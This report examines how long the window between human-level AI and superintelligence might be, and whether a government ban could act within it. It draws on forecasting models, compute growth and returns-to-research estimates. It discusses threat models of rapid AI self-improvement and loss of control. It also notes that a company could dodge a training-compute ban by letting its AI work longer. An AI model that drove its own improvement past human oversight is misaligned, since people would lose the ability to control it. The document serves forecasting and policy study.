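# The time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and whether governments could act within it

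## Where the window starts and ends

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some people who want governments to prohibit it would start the prohibition only when AI comes close, so that ordinary AI development can continue until then. Whether there is time to apply such a ban depends on the length of the window, the calendar time between a human-level milestone and superintelligence. A government that waits for the milestone has to notice it, decide on a measure and enforce that measure before the window ends. Published estimates of the window range from a few months to more than a decade, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they choose different start and end points.

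The best-known call for a prohibition does not specify when it should start. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy think tank, launched the Statement on Superintelligence, with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates among the first signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. These are conditions for lifting the ban. The Statement does not name a level of ability, an amount of computing power or a date that would trigger it. Taken literally, the signatories want the prohibition now. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to the institute's press release,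 Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (reposted in 2026). Anyone who wants to turn the Statement into a law that takes effect later would have to choose the trigger.

### Good and Bostrom

The worry that the window might be short goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind (reprinted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

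Good didn't say in that passage how long any of this would take. He also started with a machine already far more capable than any person, which is roughly where forecasters today end the window. They start the feedback loop earlier, because an AI that is good at AI research can speed it up without being better than people at everything.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds of transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow transition takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. He modelled the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). He expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, since success attracts money, and to rise much faster after the "crossover",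 the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He concluded that a fast or moderate transition was likely, though he didn't exclude a slow one.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates how far an ordinary useful tool is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. The guide sets out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and finds it unconvincing. The most controversial step, in its view, is the claim that if effort is high relative to difficulty before crossover, then either growth will be explosive anyway or crossover is close. One commenter objected that plenty of projects attract more effort without ever supplying most of their own inputs.

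That objection was strong in 2014, when nobody could say what crossover would look like in practice. The milestones forecasters now use are largely attempts to describe it. Bostrom's categories are also too coarse for judging a ban, since "moderate" covers both three months and nine years. And AI Impacts, a research group, says the criteria for whether such a takeoff has occurred are "generally ambiguous".

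### The milestones

The most careful definitions come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its earliest candidate for the start of the window is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather lay off every human software engineer than stop using AI for software engineering. Under the formal test in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI must work alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, and do as much coding as the human staff would without any AI.

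The next milestone is full research automation, when AI can also replace every human researcher at the company. Besides coding skill, this takes research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The project requires the AI's taste to match that of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one.

Top-expert AI matches or beats the leading human experts at virtually every cognitive task, in AI research and other fields. An AI passes the test for this level if, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all of them at once.

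Surveys of AI researchers tend to use a different milestone. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and defined human-level AI as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider whether this was feasible, regardless of adoption. This milestone is much more demanding than top-expert AI, because "every task" includes physical work and "more cheaply" adds a condition on cost. An AI could be far beyond all human scientists while robots were still poor at plumbing, in which case this milestone would arrive after superintelligence and the window measured from it would be negative.

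Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on small differences in wording. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when they were asked about every *occupation* instead, the date moved to 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the difference.

The end of the window needs a definition too, because "much better than the best humans" is vague. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligence as a system that, on virtually every cognitive task, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. The project measures these gaps in standard deviations, and it takes the median professional from an imaginary population in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job in question. If the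 best human at a task is 4 standard deviations above that median, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches, a superintelligence would have to be 12 above it. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 10^32 would be that good, so the scale at that point is pure extrapolation. The definition still gives forecasters a specific threshold to debate.

Other definitions end the window much sooner. The press release for the Statement defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", without requiring it to be *much* better. AI at the level of top experts would very nearly meet that definition, so a window that started there would last almost no time. The note accompanying the Statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, requires more of the AI, which must "significantly outperform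 all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A legislator who used the first wording would have noticeably less time than one who used the second, even if AI developed in exactly the same way.

### Why no single day need mark human level

AI reaches human level at different tasks at different times. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 specific tasks. Respondents gave most of them even odds of being feasible within ten years, but their estimate was 17 years for wiring a new house, 19 for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 27 for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

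The abilities needed for AI research can also arrive at different times. The AI Futures Project's summer 2026 update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The project's forecasters still expected the Automated Coder to arrive later. If the result holds up on messier research questions, full research automation could follow the Automated Coder almost immediately, eliminating much of the expected window.

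Averaging over tasks doesn't solve the problem. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, said in the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that if AIs can do some tasks that humans can't, and humans can do some that AIs can't, then any measure of what AI can do on half of all tasks depends heavily on which tasks are included. If a statute took effect at "human level", whoever chose the tasks would therefore determine when it started.

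### How much the choice of start matters

In early 2026, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, told Filan that his median estimate was about 1.25 years from Automated Coder to top-expert AI and about two years from Automated Coder to superintelligence. On these figures, a window that starts at the Automated Coder lasts about two years, and more than half of it has typically passed by the time top-expert AI arrives.

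The range around these medians is very wide. Lifland's 80th percentile for the whole period was ten years or a bit more. In December 2025 he had put a 30% chance on it taking less than one year and a 60% chance on less than three. The project has since clarified that its forecasts assume AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That is the right assumption for judging a late trigger, because it describes the time available before anyone intervenes.

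Other groups use "takeoff" for a different period. METR evaluates the abilities of AI systems, and its paper *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) measures takeoff from the point when an AI can do all of AI research. Lifland measures it from full coding automation. If both expected the step from coding to research to take a year, METR could forecast a one-year takeoff and Lifland a two-year one without disagreeing.

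### Why subtracting median dates misleads

In the same interview, Lifland put his median for the Automated Coder at about 2032, for top-expert AI at about 2035 and for superintelligence at about 2036. His median for the gap between the first two was 1.25 years, not the three years that subtracting the dates suggests. Lifland pointed out this difference himself and explained that it comes from adding two distributions with long tails.

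An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2, 5 or 15 years. The second milestone follows it after 1 year with probability two thirds, or after 6 years with probability one third, and the length of the gap has nothing to do with when the first milestone came. The median wait for the first milestone is 5 years and the median gap is 1 year. Writing the 1-year gap in two columns, because it is twice as likely, gives nine equally likely totals for the second milestone:

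| First milestone arrives after | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 years | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 15 years | 16 | 16 | 21 |

In order, the totals are 3, 3, 6, 6, 8, 11, 16, 16 and 21, and their median is 8. The median dates are therefore 8 − 5 = 3 years apart, although the gap is 1 year in two cases out of three. The occasional long gap raises the median total without changing the median gap. The middle case is also atypical, because it combines an early first milestone with an unusually long gap.

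The size of the error depends on whether the two uncertainties are linked. If the 6-year gap occurred only when the first milestone took 15 years, the possible totals would be 3, 6 and 21 years, and subtracting the medians would give the correct answer of 1 year. The AI Futures Model, the project's simulation of these steps, partly links them, because the conditions that bring the Automated Coder early also tend to speed up the later steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, isn't sure the link is right. He suspects that if the Automated Coder comes late, the next steps might go extremely fast because so much computing power will have accumulated by then.

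Subtracting mean dates does give the mean gap, which in the example is 2⅔ years. But that is a poor guide when the usual gap is one year. Someone judging a ban needs the forecaster's distribution for the gap itself. Anyone who subtracted Lifland's dates would have thought governments had more than twice the time that his median gap allows. It would be the same mistake to subtract 1.25 years from two years and conclude that nine months separate top-expert AI from superintelligence.

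In the project's early 2026 update, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his median for top-expert AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Because both medians shifted by similar amounts, the changes give very little information about the time between them.

### Chips, software and effective compute

To estimate the years between milestones, forecasters need to measure how far apart the milestones are. They usually use effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company can increase effective compute by training on more and better chips, or by finding better algorithms and data that produce a more capable system from the same chips. If a company uses 4 times as much computation as it did for its last model, and its software needs only a third as much to reach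 a given level of ability, its effective compute is 12 times as high.

More chips require factories, electricity and a great deal of money, which take time to arrange even for a company with superhuman engineers. Better software needs no new chips, so most arguments for a very short window are about software. Software progress still takes time, because a company usually has to train a model again to benefit from a new algorithm. The AI Futures Project added that training time to its forecasting model in summer 2026, which lowered the model's estimate of how likely very fast takeoffs are.

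Effective compute is less well defined than it sounds. To say that software has become three times as efficient, one has to judge two systems equally capable, and that takes a separate measure of capability. The project now calls the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", and its website by default shows an index built from many benchmarks instead. Whichever unit is used, the length of the window is the distance between two milestones divided by the rate of progress, and that rate changes along the way if AI is doing the research.

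## Estimating the window from growth in computing power

Forecasters can estimate the distance and the rate by treating AI progress as growth in effective compute. They assume that some amount of effective compute would be enough to train human-level AI, then guess how many times more a superintelligence would need. They estimate how long that increase would take by projecting spending on chips, the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of software, and multiplying the three. More elaborate versions assume that AI takes over part of the research before superintelligence is reached, which speeds up growth.

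### The calculation with steady growth

If growth in effective compute does not accelerate, the window in years is the logarithm of the compute gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take three years to close and a millionfold gap would take six. They estimate that a thousandfold increase has recently produced an improvement like the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a millionfold gap would equal two such improvements.

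The tenfold figure is approximate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies 4.5-fold annual growth in training computation by a threefold gain from better algorithms, which gives a little over tenfold. It also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that techniques applied after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add another threefold gain, which brings the total above thirtyfold. The growth in training computation is itself uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024.

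Growth in training computation could also slow down. For a while, a company can expand its largest training run faster than the supply of chips grows by giving it a bigger share of the available chips, but that share can't exceed 100%. The second row of the table shows the effect of slower growth, using an illustrative rate of 2.5-fold a year.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years for a thousandfold gap | Years for a millionfold gap |
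|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (better algorithms only) | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 7.5-fold (algorithms, plus 2.5-fold growth in computation) | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 30-fold (including gains after the main training) | 2.0 | 4.1 |

These figures are based on the assumption that AI able to replace human researchers would not change the pace of research. That is hard to believe, so the figures are more useful as a baseline than as a forecast.

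### What a millionfold gain might buy

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to describe such a gain in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a June 2025 post that he calls speculative. He starts from the point when research is fully automated. He guesses that a company could then run the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers in parallel, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Together they would supply as much labour as a million people.

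Greenblatt then supposes that every tenfold gain in effective compute triples the number of copies, multiplies their speed by 1.25 and raises their ability by about 1.2 standard deviations. After six of these gains, the company would have roughly 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed, equivalent to the labour of 4 billion people. Each copy would be about 6 standard deviations above the human range. He puts the best person in a profession of 2 million at about 5 standard deviations above the median, so these AIs would be further above the best human than the best human is above an ordinary professional.

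That still falls short of the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which requires twice the distance between the best human and the median professional. But the definition covers only ability, and Greenblatt thinks that so many fast copies would easily outcompete all of humanity at cognitive work. For a government trying to prevent a loss of control, the dangerous point might come before AI meets the definition.

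Greenblatt's median guess is that software research would deliver the whole millionfold gain in the first year after full research automation, if the company went as fast as possible. That would be about five years of ordinary AI progress in one year. The guess depends on how strongly AI can speed up its own software research, which can't be determined from growth in computing power.

### Davidson's model and how it has aged

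Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, worked out the method in detail for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He mainly studied a period before the window, from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could take over all of them. "Readily" meant that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority.

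Davidson's best guess was that AI at the end of this period would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI at the start, though he found anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible. The evidence for this estimate was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of about 100,000-fold. Extrapolating from the correlation between human brain size and IQ suggested a gap of only about a hundredfold. He noted that the brain comparison doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are. An AI with a few great strengths might automate many tasks long before it could do the rest.

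In Davidson's simplest calculation, human investment alone increased effective compute about threefold a year, so crossing the gap took eight years. A fuller simulation with more delays and bottlenecks raised the estimate to 12 years, and adding partial automation then lowered it to five.

Automation raises research output because people can concentrate on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI automates a fraction *f* of research tasks, people have 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labour for each remaining task, and output rises by at least that factor. With a very large number of AIs working on the automated tasks, Davidson's best guess for the maximum factor was 1/(1 − *f*)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters would multiply it by between 4 and 64. The remaining human tasks limit the gain until all of them are automated,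 so most of the acceleration comes late.

When Davidson ran the simulation many times with different plausible inputs, the median fell to about three years. He then adjusted the results by judgement, for example to allow for sudden jumps that the model couldn't represent:

| Davidson's probability that the step from 20% to 100% takes no longer than this | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI software and chip research |
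|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

The three-year median is roughly the warning a government would get before human-level AI, if it could recognise the 20% mark. It does not measure how long a government would have to act if it waited for human-level AI.

Davidson discussed the window only briefly, guessing that less than a year would separate AI that matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks from AI that very significantly surpasses them. His main reason was that human-level AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, while software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort meant ten times the pace, a year would bring ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain. This calculation leaves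 out diminishing returns, so it is only a reason to take a short window seriously. Davidson's window also starts when AI matches a typical professional, and it would be shorter if it started when AI matched top experts.

Progress since 2023 has been faster than Davidson assumed. He expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow about fivefold a year once investors recognised AI's potential, then slow to 2.5-fold. At tenfold a year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes four years instead of eight, even without help from AI. With Davidson's original settings, the model put human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. His argument for a window of less than a year has also become somewhat stronger, because software that improves threefold a year doubles in under eight months.

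### GATE and the period after full automation

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, puts effective compute into a model of the whole economy. Davidson chose the path of investment himself, whereas in *GATE* an imaginary planner invests whatever amount yields the most valuable stream of consumption over time. In the model, AI automates work, the economy grows, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

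Software improves according to this equation, where *S* is software efficiency and *R* is spending on software research:

growth rate of *S* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × *R*^λ

The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research, and λ determines how much extra spending helps. If φ is positive, each improvement is harder to find than the last. Hardware progress follows an equation of the same form, but it benefits only the chips bought afterwards, whereas better software makes every existing chip more useful.

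*GATE* also accounts for the computation an AI uses while it works, which can partly replace training computation. In one example, an AI allowed to use 100 times as much computation on a hard task performs as though its training run had been ten times as large. This is a problem for a ban that starts at a fixed amount of training computation, because a company could stay below the limit and still reach the same ability by letting its AI work for longer.

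With *GATE*'s median settings, human-level AI arrives in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. The project also points out that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model the period after full research automation well. That period makes up most of the window. *GATE* leaves out AI-driven research in fields other than AI hardware and software, and it treats training as a continuous process. Treating training as continuous hardly matters in a forecast covering decades, but it matters a great deal if the window lasts nine months and each new AI system takes three months to train. Davidson's model and *GATE* are both better at estimating when the window might open than how long it will last.

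### Slower loops through chips

A company that runs out of software improvements could still reach superintelligence by using better chips or more of them, and AI could help with both. Davidson et al.'s *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI designs better chips from one in which AI and robots build more of them. In both loops, the extra computing power produces more capable AI, which then improves the next round of chips or factories.

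Both loops are slower than the software loop. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Chip factories need months to adopt a new technology, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many new chips as already exist would take about another year. A company could get enough of the new chips for its largest training run sooner by claiming a bigger share of them. New factories take years to build. Advanced AI might shorten all of these delays.

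The chip loops are slower than the software loop, but they may help keep progress accelerating. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress once AI does all the research. The estimate rises to about 75% when they add chip design and about 90% when they also add chip production. They call these numbers very rough and set aside human obstacles such as regulation. They are optimistic about chip design partly because each doubling of hardware research has historically produced about five doublings in computation per dollar.

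They also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Software might improve effective compute by a factor of about 10^12, chip technology by a further 10^6 and chip production by another 10^5, using only energy available on Earth. If the gap to superintelligence is a millionfold, software alone could in principle cover it. But it might stall much earlier. In one scenario they find plausible, software improves rapidly at first, then slows after a thousandfold gain.

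In that scenario, chips would have to provide the remaining thousandfold of a millionfold gap. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, this would take about seven and a half years. If automated design and construction doubled the pace, so that computing power grew 6.25-fold a year, it would take just under four years. A stall in software could therefore lengthen the window from months to several years. Governments would also have more places to intervene, since the work would depend on chip factories and specialised suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

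Existing factories can't sustain the current growth in computing power indefinitely. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that about 15% of advanced chip-making capacity was going to AI. That share can double fewer than three times before further growth requires new factories. If every doubling of computing power needed twice the capacity, 2.5-fold annual growth would use up the existing capacity in about two years. Better chip designs would make it last longer. Greenblatt also expected slower growth in computing power to take perhaps two or three years to slow AI progress, so a shortage of factories might come too late to lengthen the window.

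The AI Futures Model, which omits the chip loops, gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. Eli Lifland raised this to 60% in his own forecast. Automated chip research and production were among his main reasons, and he thought even a year might be long enough for them to make a substantial difference.

### How the method fails

The length of the window depends almost entirely on how much more effective compute superintelligence needs than human-level AI, and that amount is a guess. Greenblatt's figures show how wide the range is. Suppose the best human in a field is 5 standard deviations above the median and the AI starts 1 below the best human. To meet the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, the AI has to gain 11 standard deviations. At Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 for each tenfold increase in effective compute, that takes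 more than a billionfold increase, or about nine years at tenfold a year. He based the 1.2 largely on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people. He also looked at AlphaGo Zero, an AI that taught itself the board game Go, whose progress suggested 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At 4, the AI would need less than a thousandfold increase, which would take under three years at the same rate.

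Nobody has observed an AI anywhere near this range across all cognitive tasks, so there is no good way to choose between these figures. A more precise estimate of chip growth wouldn't help much, because assuming tenfold instead of 7.5-fold annual growth shortens the wait by about an eighth, while the two conversion rates differ by a factor of more than three.

Using one number for all abilities creates a separate problem. *GATE* ranks tasks on a single scale of difficulty, so an AI with more effective compute can do everything a weaker one can, plus some harder tasks. In practice, one new algorithm might reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without adding any, while another might make a previously impossible task possible but save little compute. Both could count as the same gain in effective compute. *GATE* acknowledges that important thresholds could arrive earlier or later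 than a single index would predict.

Davidson's model can produce a date for AI that could automate 30% of research and development but, as he pointed out, it can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. This matters for a ban because lawmakers may care most about a few particular abilities.

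## Estimating the window from AI that improves its own software

Once AI does the research that makes AI better, the pace of progress depends on how good the AI already is. Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder as it advances, and forecasters have adapted it to a company whose AI has replaced its researchers. They usually hold the company's chips fixed to isolate the effect of better software. The window they estimate starts when AI has fully automated the research.

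### The feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the loop with a simplified model. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company can run its AI on half the computing power, so the same chips support two AI researchers. The pace of progress from there depends on how many papers the next doubling of efficiency takes.

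Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. Taken literally, this arithmetic gives infinite efficiency after eight months. Because the number of researchers doubles each time, progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles.

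A real company would start with far more than one AI researcher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. AI agents generated an average of about 500,000 tokens per task in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than current AI, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which still leaves at least 2 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

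### The growth equation and r

The equation has the same form as the one *GATE* uses for software, with research effort in place of spending:

growth rate of *S* = *a* × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is again software efficiency, *a* is a constant, and *E* is research effort, roughly the number of equally good researchers at work. The exponent λ accounts for the effort lost when researchers working at the same time repeat some of each other's work or wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time software efficiency doubles.

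While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full research automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *S*. Substituting *S* for *E* leaves:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ − β)

Each time *S* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), and the time to the next doubling changes by the inverse, 2^(β − λ). If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

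Forecasters can estimate r from the past, when people did the research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works because the equation implies that if research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, software efficiency eventually grows λ/β, or r, times as fast. So r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

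But r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. If λ is 1.4 and β is 1, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If λ is 0.28 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.4, but each doubling takes 95% as long as the one before, a difference that becomes very large over 20 doublings.

It is also unclear what counts as a doubling when AI gets smarter as well as cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson treat a gain in ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many copies would. That assumes enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. In its simulations, progress becomes self-sustaining only if both efficiency and ability improve fast enough, which happens in 49% of runs.

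### Measuring r

Epoch AI produced the most relevant early estimate by comparing how quickly researchers had reduced the computation needed to train image-recognition systems with how quickly the number of researchers had grown. Its median for r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also cite Epoch AI's central estimates for four other kinds of software, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. They give these estimates less weight because most of the programs don't use the deep learning behind current AI.

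As a further check, Eth and Davidson compared how fast algorithms in general improve with how fast the number of people working on them grows. The median algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they warn that this figure rests on questionable assumptions.

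Their own best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They raised the measured values because the data leave out improvements made after an AI's main training and most gains in ability. Either omission could mean the true value is up to twice as high. The size of these corrections is a judgement.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above the threshold of 1, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include it.

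Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these data are poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in modern language models, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. To measure output, they had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress. They suspect that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have sped it up.

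They also measured research effort by OpenAI's spending on computing power, which grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and its staff numbers, which grew about 2.3-fold. With computing power given two thirds of the weight, combined research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency improved about threefold. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs, both on a logarithmic scale, gives an r of about 0.96. This measure has a similar flaw, because OpenAI also benefits from outside research. If that research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, the true r would be higher.

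All of these figures assume that AI can supply research effort by itself. If experiments also need more computing power, r could be much lower. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this divides all their estimates by three, to below 1. The size of the correction is disputed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite answers to its title question from two versions of its model.

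The equation might also fail at high speeds. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. After full research automation, effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In a July 2026 note on a related economic model, two METR researchers identify the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop (METR, 2026). They still could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

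### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the growth equation to estimate how much progress would fit into the first year. It starts from AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 copies, each as capable as the company's average researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The AI Futures Project's version of full research automation is more demanding because it requires the research taste of the company's best researcher. Davidson and Houlden think their starting point is probably closer to an AI that codes like the best programmers but has weaker taste, in which case their window would open near the Automated Coder.

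Davidson and Houlden's results depend mainly on three inputs. The first is how much faster software progress becomes when the company puts this AI to work. They use a range of 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. The evidence is mostly informed guesses. Five AI researchers surveyed gave figures that imply a speed-up of about 10 when asked for a total, and about 28 when asked about each source of improvement separately. Another survey asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power, and the answers suggested a speed-up of 21. A simple economic calculation gives 15. Under the labour exponents Davidson and Houlden assume, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 5.5. They chose a median below all of these estimates, partly because earlier and weaker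 AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

For r, they started with Epoch AI's measured value for image recognition and adjusted it five times:

| Consideration | r after adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency compared with number of researchers | 1.4 | Epoch AI's data |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, combined by judgement |
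| Improvements after the main training | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers stop getting larger computers that open up new, easy discoveries | 1.7 | Two conflicting measurements of progress in image recognition |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation | 1.2 | Assumption that r falls steadily to zero at the limits of software |

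The result is close to Davidson and Houlden's starting figure only because large corrections happen to cancel out. Without the doubling in the second row, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. Because their result was so uncertain, they used a range from a third of it to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6.

The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The estimate is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so training could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations while learning to be an expert. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matches the efficiency of human learning.

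Davidson and Houlden then ask how much better an AI could learn than people do. The brain has about 10^14 connections but, at one piece of information a second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. A rule of thumb for training language models, extrapolated to the brain, suggests that it should receive far more data for its size and that a further efficiency gain of about 30,000-fold is possible. Better data and better learning algorithms could bring other gains. Davidson and Houlden say this part involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and consider it the least certain of the three inputs.

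They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges, which gave the following probabilities:

| Total AI progress, measured at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The left-hand column counts progress from both chips and software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently provided half of that progress, so achieving three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress. They hold computing power constant, which makes the results conservative, but they assume that nobody pauses to check whether the AI is safe. Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changes the figures. If AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation, the chance of ten or more years of progress in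 one year rises to 32%, largely because that version uses more favourable values for r and the distance to the limits.

They also estimate a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates at all, which follows from the range they chose for r, 0.4 to 3.6. They gave equal probability to equal ratios, so r was as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. On that scale, the share of the range above 1 is log(3.6)/log(9), or 58%. A slightly different range would have given a noticeably different probability.

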